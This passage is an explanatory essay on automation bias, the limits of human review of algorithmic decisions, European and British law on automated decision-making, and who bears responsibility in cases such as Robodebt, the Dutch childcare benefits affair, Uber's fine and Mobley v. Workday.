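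Adding a second reviewer may not help much. In another flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that pairs missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone (*Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?*, 2000). Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events.

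### Following the advice one already believes

Reviewers sometimes reject advice, but not always for good reasons. In three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

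The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either an algorithm or an expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Human review can therefore make a fair system unfair. If the software recommends stopping payments equally often in two groups, and officers make exceptions mostly for one of them, the other group loses more payments.

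Selective adherence appeared in an experiment whose participants were not officials, but it did not appear in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. That is plausible, but officials may also have learned from the scandal which answer looked right in a survey.

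Dutch police officers in *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations did not change how much the officers trusted them. Such officers may reject faulty advice when they know better, but an agency cannot rely on software to correct their prejudices.

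The Dutch results are more compatible with Skitka's than they seem. Skitka compared people who had a machine's help with people who had none. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from a machine with advice from an expert, so their participants could have relied too heavily on both. Skitka's students were also busy with a joystick, while the Dutch participants had the conflicting evidence in front of them. An officer with a long queue is more like the students than the Dutch participants.

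Advice influences reviewers more when they have little else on which to base a decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants of different races whose CVs were of similar quality. Participants chose applicants of every race at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or when the recommendations favoured no race. When the AI favoured one group, participants chose that group's applicants up to 90 per cent of the time. No single recommendation was obviously wrong, because both applicants were suitable. The bias was visible only across many cases, so a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot notice it.

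The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025 that, in an experiment, about 1,400 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as one designed to be fair.

Expertise doesn't solve the problem either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a small trial in Pakistan, released in 2025 before peer review, in which 44 doctors trained in using AI diagnosed written cases with a language model's help. Doctors scored about 85 per cent when the model's advice was sound and about 73 per cent when the researchers had put errors into its advice on half of the cases.

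### What oversight policies take for granted

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about two controversial American risk assessment tools. The least demanding documents restrict decisions made "solely" by machine. Others stress that officials must keep their discretion to depart from the algorithm's output. The most demanding require the human contribution to be "meaningful", as Washington State does for important decisions that involve facial recognition.

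Green finds two flaws in policies that require a human to review automated decisions. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do the review these policies require. Because the policies assume that people can, they also make it acceptable to use systems that would otherwise look too error-prone or unfair. A legislature that would never let a poor model stop payments on its own may let it do so if an officer has to click "approve". When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can both blame the officer.

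One could reply that even a poor reviewer catches some mistakes. But reviewers also introduce mistakes when they reject good advice. Suppose the software makes 10,000 recommendations and 500 are wrong. Officers correct 40 per cent of the wrong ones, which removes 200 mistakes, but they also overturn 3 per cent of the 9,500 right ones, which adds 285. The office ends up with 585 mistakes instead of 500. In general, review reduces mistakes only if

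c × m > w × (1 − m),

where m is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong ones that reviewers correct, and w is the share of right ones that they overturn. In this example, w has to be below about 2.1 per cent. The more accurate the software is, the harder this condition is to meet.

Human review could still be worthwhile if wrongly stopping a payment does more harm than wrongly continuing one. The law may also require a person to consider each claimant's circumstances, however accurate the software is.

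Green would still allow algorithms and human review, but he wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The agency could not use the system until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This would move the main decision to people who can see the whole system and could notice a bias that no single file reveals. It would also take time, and an agency might produce its evidence in a trial where reviewers were fresh and knew somebody was watching.

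An office could get better evidence by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers catch, with a safeguard so that no claimant loses money. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish adapted the term for cases where the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control. This protects the system's reputation at the person's expense.

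One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots let the aircraft stall. The pilots made serious errors, but Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on those errors and neglected the design of an automated system that had left the pilots with little practice in flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

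A benefits officer can be in the same position without any emergency. The office gives her two minutes per file and a software recommendation that is usually right. When a newspaper reports that a sick man lost his payment, the minister can say that an officer approved the decision. Parliament then has a person to hold responsible, and may stop asking who set the two-minute limit or chose the software. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* makes the related point that a person may be formally responsible for a decision while relying too heavily on the machine.

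Blaming reviewers could make them more careful, but this depends on what else they might be blamed for. Suppose an officer thinks a recommendation has probability π (pi) of being wrong. If she follows it and it is wrong, she suffers a cost F. If she departs from it and it was right, she suffers a cost D. If she cares only about these costs, she departs from the recommendation when

π × F > (1 − π) × D.

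An officer who wrongly follows the software can say that anyone would have done the same, an excuse she loses if she overrides it. Suppose she expects a penalty of 5 for wrongly following the software and 20 for wrongly overriding it. She will then override it only when she is more than 80 per cent sure that it is wrong. If the office raises the penalty for wrongly following it to 20, she will override it whenever she thinks it more likely wrong than right.

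A harsher penalty works only if the officer can judge how likely the software is to be wrong. An officer who has no time to open the medical letter cannot tell bad recommendations from good ones, so the penalty punishes her for bad luck. The office would do better to lower D, for instance by not penalising officers who override the software and record a sensible reason. It must also be accountable for the officers' working conditions, whatever a court decides about the software vendor's liability.

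### When European law treats a decision as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that safeguards are necessary even when an exception applies. Under the contract and consent exceptions, these include the chance to contest the decision with a human being.

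In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article to let a company automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could make it. A year later, Mills & Reeve still described the rule in its original form.

The word "solely" could make Article 22 easy to avoid, since an office might only need someone to press a button. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited this in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave only general information and argued that the lender made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low.

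The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA could have said that it decided nothing and the lender could not have explained a score it did not calculate. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked for real as well as formal authority. It did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score, so a bank that combines one with several other checks still cannot be sure whether the ruling applies.

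In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered complaints from drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The authority found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, had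 permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low, and had not told drivers enough about this.

Uber disputes part of this account. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's claims that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes temporary suspensions, during which drivers also lost their Uber income. Uber told Nairametrics (*Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions*, 2026) that it had stopped the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022.

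Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board noted in October 2026 that no court had yet given a final judgment. Large fines do not always survive appeal, and a Luxembourg court sent a €746 million fine against Amazon back to the regulator, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

Even if the fine stands, it may not settle how much a reviewer has to do. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, worked with the Dutch authority on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the deactivations counted as automated because no human intervened at all. The Dutch authority addressed the harder case, in which a person does review the decision, in draft guidance published for consultation in March 2025. PPC Land reports that, under the draft, reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm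 and must use it when warranted. Review by an officer who may overrule the software, but whose manager questions every exception, would probably fail that test.

### Britain's more permissive rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser rules. An organisation may now make significant automated decisions on the basis of its legitimate interests, which EU law does not allow. It must tell people about these decisions and let them contest the result and have a human review it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information, such as health data.

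The Act also defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This is clearer than the word "solely" alone, because a person who approves everything unread is not meaningfully involved. But the Act lets the government specify by regulation which kinds of involvement qualify, so a minister whose department uses the software could help define the test that the department has to pass.

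Mills & Reeve warn that Uber's process would not necessarily have been lawful in Britain, since the safeguards still apply. The larger change is that the British rule lets an organisation wait until somebody complains before involving a person, whereas the EU's rule requires an organisation that cannot use an exception to involve one before it decides. A reviewer who sees only contested cases can give each more time and hear the claimant's account. But people who do not realise that a decision was wrong will not ask for a review, and a driver may lose a week's income before one takes place.

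### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns the design of high-risk systems, so its duties fall mainly on developers. They must build each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

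Together, the two articles cover information, competence and authority. Neither sets a minimum time for each case, though a court might read one into "support", and neither gives reviewers a reason to disagree with the system. Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a modest goal, because the students in Skitka's study knew their aid could be wrong and still followed its bad advice.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification matters because Skitka's pairs worked side by side and did no better than individuals. Two officers who each examine the photographs without knowing the other's answer are more likely to catch a mistake, as long as neither assumes that the other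 will.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect a few days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits, hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a claimant in the EU who suspects that nobody really reviewed her case has to rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR and on national law.

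## Who bears the consequences of a wrong automated decision

A claimant who proves that nobody really reviewed her case still needs somebody to restore her payments and compensate her for what she lost. Several parties may have contributed to the mistake, including a minister who wanted savings, a manager who set the targets, a company that built the software and an officer who clicked "approve".

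A sanction can change people's conduct only if they could have acted differently. An officer who cannot see the claimant's evidence is equally likely to be blamed whatever she does, so even a very large sanction gives her no reason to act differently.

People who could not have prevented a particular mistake may still have had a choice earlier. A manager could have bought different software, delayed its launch or paid for more checks. Much of the disagreement about responsibility for automated decisions is over whether such choices are enough to hold someone responsible for the result.

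### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for them. One answer is to blame the person at the top, who may have known nothing about the decision. Another is to blame the whole organisation, which treats the official who designed a bad policy the same as the one who objected to it.

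Thompson preferred to judge each official's personal responsibility by asking whether their acts or omissions contributed to the result, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. Ignorance is a poor excuse for an official who should have found out. On this view, if ten officials all knew that a policy was unlawful and could all have stopped it, each may bear full blame rather than a tenth of it.

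Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), where she described four barriers to accountability:

- Many hands: designers, programmers, testers and managers all work on a program, often in different companies, and no single person's fault may explain a failure.
- Bugs: people think errors in software are inevitable, so they treat the harm as bad luck instead of asking whether somebody was careless.
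- The computer as scapegoat: people say that "the computer" made a mistake, and stop looking for a person who did.
- Ownership without liability: software companies insist on their rights as owners, but their licences disclaim responsibility for what the software does.

Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software contained errors, but the manufacturer had also removed hardware safety locks that earlier models had, and it was slow to believe reports of injuries. Blaming only the software would have ignored those decisions. Nissenbaum recommended clearer standards of care for programmers, and strict liability for software that has a large effect on people. Under strict liability, the producer pays for the harm even if nobody can prove carelessness.

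### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias made a more radical argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Some machines keep learning while in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will do.
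3. Neither of them therefore has enough control over such a machine.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines or accept that some of the harm they do will be nobody's responsibility.

The first premise is too strong if it means someone must be able to predict each mistake. An office that knows its model wrongly stops 5 per cent of payments cannot say which claimants will suffer, but it can expect that some will, and it uses the model anyway. Many models also stop learning before an office starts using them, so the office can test the version that will make the decisions. The argument is more convincing when a system fails in a way no reasonable test would have revealed. It may then be unfair to blame the office, though the office could still owe the claimant compensation.

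### Imperfect delegation

Accountability can fail even when the software is simple. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) begins with an ideal case in which a person gives a task to software, the software serves the person's goals as intended, and the person understands how relying on it affects their beliefs. That person remains fully responsible for the result. Real delegation often falls short of this ideal in one of three ways.

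Responsibility is distributed when several people determine how software is used. Loi and Spielkamp describe a personnel officer who uses a program to rate job applicants. Her managers have trained her badly, given her little time and strongly encouraged her to use the program for every vacancy. If the program treats applicants unfairly, it is hard to say whom to sanction, because she would have worked differently under other managers.

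The second is induced acceptance, where somebody relies on a system even though it serves another party's goals, because the alternatives are worse. Their example is a woman who joins a social network because all her friends use it, although its designers want to maximise the time she spends looking at a screen. A benefits office may be in a similar position if the only software it can afford was designed to recover as much money as possible.

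The third is acceptance through ignorance, where users do not understand what the system does. The personnel officer may sincerely explain that the rating was the fairest method available to her, without knowing that the program is unsuitable for that job. The rejected applicant still has no satisfactory reason, and Loi and Spielkamp add that punishing the officer would not make up for this.

### Holding the deployer to account

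One reply to all these arguments is that whoever chose to use the system can always be required to answer for it. Loi and Spielkamp accept that delegating a task to software remains the person's own act. In *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, Montgomery (2026) argues that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that designed, configured, bought and benefited from the system, because software cannot bear it. The same principle applies when people delegate to other people. Australia's Public Service Commissioner wrote in an Australian Public Service Commission statement that leaders who delegate functions to their staff remain accountable for the work.

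The deployer is a sensible place to start because it could have chosen not to use the system, and it can negotiate with the vendor over testing and who pays for mistakes. The claimant can also easily find the deployer, whose name is on her letter.

The reply is stronger as an argument about who must explain and pay than about who deserves blame. Lechterman points out that Nissenbaum thought people can be accountable for harm they are not morally responsible for, such as harm caused by a pet or a subordinate. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite they had no reason to expect.

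Holding only the deployer accountable can also mean that whoever made the important choices never has to answer for them. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a company whose chief executive has better principles than the government and builds them into software that the government does not understand. The public benefits, but the company decides how the government treats people without owing the public an explanation. Loi and Spielkamp call this a benign form of technocracy. The government can still answer for buying the software, but it cannot explain principles that it did not choose or know about.

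### When checking pays for the deployer

A deployer that has to pay for its mistakes has a reason to look for them. Suppose it is deciding whether to have somebody check each automated decision before it takes effect. Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, q the share of those errors that a check would catch, c the share of errors that lead to a successful claim, and D the cost of each claim. A deployer that cares only about its own costs will check if the cost per decision, K, satisfies

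K ≤ e × q × c × D.

Suppose the deployer makes 10,000 decisions and 5 per cent are wrong. Checks catch 60 per cent of these 500 errors, or 300. Without the checks, 10 per cent of the 300 people affected would have made a successful claim, costing the deployer $2,000 each. The checks therefore save the deployer $60,000, or $6 per decision, which is the most it could spend on them without losing money. If twice as many people would have claimed successfully, that limit would be $12.

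The deployer's costs do not include the harm to people who never claim. If each wrong decision does $2,000 of harm to the person affected, preventing errors is worth up to $60 per decision. A self-interested deployer will not pay for a $20 check, even though the check would prevent $60 of harm. A court could correct this by multiplying damages by ten. A legislature could make it easier to claim, or require the deployer to compensate everyone affected without waiting for claims.

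The deployer's incentive is weaker still if it profits from its mistakes. Let g be what it gains from each one, for example by collecting a debt that nobody owed. The limit becomes

K ≤ e × q × (c × D − g),

where D includes repaying the money. In the same example, c × D is $200. If g is $150, checking is worth only $1.50 per decision. If g is $200 or more, the deployer has no financial reason to check even if checking is free, because correcting its mistakes would cost it money.

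The formula may understate the incentive to pay for checks, since many deployers care about more than money and a scandal can cost far more than the compensation claims. But it may overstate the incentive in a public body, where taxpayers pay the compensation and the manager who refused to pay for checks may have moved to another job.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme collected money from people who did not owe it. It compared the income welfare recipients had declared with tax office records and treated discrepancies as possible overpayments. After pilots in 2015, the Department of Human Services launched the online system in September 2016. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

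The program's main fault was that it averaged income. The law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period, which the program divided evenly across fortnights.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully declares no income. The program spreads her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and assumes she earned A$500 in each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100, the program calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. The scheme's usual 10 per cent penalty brings this to A$2,860, although she owes nothing.

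Parliament had set the rule about fortnightly income, and neither the department nor Cabinet could change it without new legislation. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy. This division made it easier for the legal problem to go unaddressed.

Before Robodebt, staff examined about 20,000 discrepancies a year and asked employers for details when necessary. The new system sent 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to find payslips that could be five years old. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Designers omitted the compliance division's telephone number from the letters so that people would respond online. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had dealt with.

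**Who knew?** Warnings reached officials several times:

- In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law.
- In February 2015, a written briefing told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, approved further work on it.
- By early March 2015, the proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary.
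- In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz drafted advice that averaging was not permissible. The department neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it.
- In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government announced in November that it would stop raising debts that way.

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, welfare recipients could not get an explanation of their debts because the notices did not show how the program had calculated the amount. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman asked about the scheme's legal basis in 2017, the Department of Social Services gave him an untrue account of why its earlier concerns no longer applied. He accepted this account, and his report concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited the report against their critics,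 which left the scheme better protected than if he had not investigated.

Some tribunal members rejected averaging. The department obeyed their orders in individual cases but kept using the method on everyone else. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions. When a recipient went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. Another case, *Amato*, ended that November with a settlement and a court declaration that averaged tax data could not establish a debt.

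The people wrongly charged paid first. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them and cancelled unpaid debts. It settled a class action in 2020 and distributed about A$112 million in compensation in 2022. Evidence from the royal commission led the claimants' lawyers to appeal, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved this settlement on 23 June 2026. People who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, but individually assessed payments will not start until mid-2028.

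Beach's (2026) judgment summary in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration" and refers to "ministerial incompetence". The revised claim alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew the conduct was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to that possibility. The parties settled, so that claim did not go to trial.

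The New Daily (2026) puts Robodebt's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Refunds and both settlements come to about A$1.4 billion, so the larger figure presumably includes cancelled debts. The government had expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

### What happened to the Robodebt officials

An inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. They included two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. The inquiry found that Campbell had resumed averaging in 2017 when she knew, or ought to have known, that it could produce inaccurate debts, and that Leon had misrepresented the department's legal position to the Ombudsman in 2019.

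The two former officials could not be sanctioned because they had left the public service. For the following five years, they must disclose the findings if asked when they seek public service work. The inquiry recommended reprimands, fines or demotions for the four officials still employed, one of whom retired before a sanction could take effect. A sanction such as the loss of a pension, which Becker and Stigler proposed, could also have applied to those who had left.

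The royal commission had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. In a statement quoted in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*, the anti-corruption body said it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose sanctions. It reconsidered after its inspector found that its head had taken part in the decision despite a conflict of interest.

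In March 2026 the anti-corruption body, the NACC, found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials in the other department while they prepared the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, it attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. The NACC was deciding whether the six had acted corruptly, so clearing someone did not mean that they had been careful.

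The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, partly because criminal courts could not use key admissions they had made during the investigation. Making people answer questions may therefore reveal more about what happened but make it harder to punish them for it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays benefits that cover part of parents' childcare costs. During the 2010s it demanded large repayments from thousands of parents, often after wrongly treating them as fraudsters. Software had a smaller role than in Robodebt. A risk model helped select applications for checks, while officials and a harsh reading of the law turned small errors into ruinous debts.

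The tax authority held the mandate, but the limits of that mandate were less clear than in Robodebt. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back, even when the shortfall was small. The Council of State, the highest administrative court in such cases, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could reduce the amount, so the courts had approved much of the harshness while it was happening. Separately, the tax authority's risk model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as one factor, which the Dutch data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory.

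In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that the authority had acted wrongly in a case involving hundreds of families. She recommended compensation, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The national ombudsman also criticised the authority's treatment of these families that year.

Parents asked why they had lost their benefits, and some received files with many pages blacked out. Members of parliament questioned ministers for years and often got incomplete answers. *Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry published in December 2020, criticised the tax authority and ministers. It also criticised parliament, which had passed the strict law, and the judges who had upheld its application.

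Parents lost savings, homes and jobs. The government has recognised tens of thousands of them as victims and offered each at least €30,000. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but an election was already due in March. Mark Rutte's party won it, and he returned as prime minister. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, partly because the state is immune from prosecution. The data protection authority's €2.75 million fine against the tax authority only moved public money from one body to another.

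Matthias's responsibility gap does not explain either Robodebt or the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Robodebt's calculation was simple division, and the Dutch tax authority chose to include nationality in its model. In both countries, someone inside the government had identified the legal problem years before the government corrected it.

### Deployer or vendor

Private companies have also tried to place responsibility elsewhere. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about discounts after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy, stated on a page linked from the chatbot's answer, did not allow claims after travel.

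Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a passenger, Moffatt. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He received C$812.02, including interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts, and few passengers would go to a tribunal for that amount, so it gives airlines only a small financial reason to test their chatbots.

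Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and all of them rejected him. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he sued the software vendor, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. Montgomery considers this the reverse of Air Canada's argument, since Air Canada blamed the software and Workday pointed to the people using it.

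In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting candidates. She later gave preliminary approval for older applicants to bring their age claims together. According to People of Color in Tech (2026), she reasoned that Workday's recommendations had allegedly made them all compete on unequal terms. Workday had speculated that the group could include hundreds of millions of people.

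Her ruling of 22 June 2026 concerned California's employment discrimination law. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Workday had argued that its liability as an agent must depend on its customers' liability. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own regulated activities. The law could also cover applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly designed and operated the tools from its California headquarters.

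Judge Lin also let one plaintiff continue with a claim that the software had used signs such as medical leave to screen out people with disabilities. She dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a claim that Workday was liable for how it hired its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether the federal age discrimination law allows job applicants to bring such claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

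These rulings decide which claims can go ahead. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, and proving it may be difficult. In May 2026 another judge held that the plaintiffs could not see the company's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and lawyer-client privilege protected it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

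There is a good economic argument for making vendors liable as well as employers. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi proposed holding liable whoever could avoid the harm most cheaply. A vendor can compare results across thousands of employers and correct a model once for all of them, whereas a small employer may see too few applicants to notice a pattern. But the employer may be the only one who knows that it has set an unreasonable cut-off or used the tool for an unsuitable job. In *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences*, Rana (2026) similarly argues that a company's responsibility should grow with its control over the design and data, its ability to foresee harm, and its exclusive access to the evidence.

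When courts hold both the employer and the vendor liable, the vendor has a reason to improve the model and the employer has a reason to use it carefully. Each has less reason to do so if only the other is liable. Holding both liable works as long as a powerful vendor cannot use its contracts to pass the whole cost back to small customers.

### What different remedies do

A remedy can repair harm, discourage somebody from causing it again, or do both. The table compares five.

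| Remedy | What it repairs | Whom it deters |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal of the decision | The claimant's payment or status, but not what she lost while waiting | The deployer, but only slightly if it can repeat the mistake in other cases |
| Compensation | Financial loss and some distress | Whoever pays, if enough people claim |
| Fine | Nothing directly | The organisation, if the fine exceeds what it gained |
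| Dismissal | Nothing directly | Managers and officials who want to keep their jobs |
| Withdrawal of the system | Nothing already lost, but it prevents further harm | Deployers and vendors that profit from the system |

Claimants need wrong decisions reversed, but Robodebt's operators lost little from each reversal because they could give up one debt and keep collecting thousands of others. To make reversals more effective, the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the tribunal publish important first-level decisions and that the welfare agency bring significant ones to the attention of senior officials.

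Compensation deters more when it covers a whole group. In 2023 iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the American employment regulator that its software automatically rejected older applicants. The case involved more than 200 people, so an equal split would give each less than $1,825. Rana notes that the company also had to train staff, adopt an anti-discrimination policy and accept continued monitoring. These measures could help future applicants whether or not they sued.

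A regulator can base a fine on all the people a system harmed, including those who never complained, so fines are useful against companies when few people bring claims. These fines can be large, like the €825 million penalty that Uber is appealing. Against a public body, a fine deters only if a manager or minister cares about losing that part of the budget.

Dismissal affects the official personally, but the official may leave first. It can also fall on the person nearest the mistake instead of the one who set the conditions for it, a pattern Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Even a justified threat of dismissal may encourage officials to hide mistakes. Australia's Public Service Commissioner gave a similar reason for not naming most of the Robodebt officials, arguing that fear of exposure could make people less willing to take part in future investigations.

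Withdrawing a system prevents more harm than any other remedy when the error is in the rule itself. In 2023 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, after the Federal Trade Commission alleged that its system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. A ban also removes the system's benefits, and the people who replace the system may make more mistakes than it did. A ban is therefore harder to justify when the system is usually right and somebody can correct its mistakes.

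A forum can combine these remedies by requiring a deployer that loses one case to search its records for the same error and repay everyone affected. In the deployer's formula, this raises c towards 1. The Australian government refunded Robodebt payments to about 381,000 people, but required people to register for the 2026 compensation. The New Daily reported that about 125,000 did. The refunds and the compensation had different eligibility rules, so the gap between these figures does not measure how many people missed out. Anyone eligible who did not register in time will get nothing from the new settlement, even though the government already had records of whom it had charged.

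## AI agents that act under delegated authority

Fines, dismissals and damages deter people and organisations that have something to lose. An AI agent has no salary, pension or career, yet people now give AI agents tasks that employees used to do, such as booking travel, running an online shop or searching government records. Economists developed the principal-agent model for human agents, and only part of it applies to software.

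### Which parts of the model still fit

Delegating to an AI agent raises much the same problems as delegating to a person. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that a company cannot easily tell beforehand whether a general-purpose AI agent can do a specialised job (hidden type), or afterwards whether it did the job well (hidden action). An AI agent also needs discretion, because nobody can write instructions for every situation, and supervising every step would remove most of the benefit of delegating.

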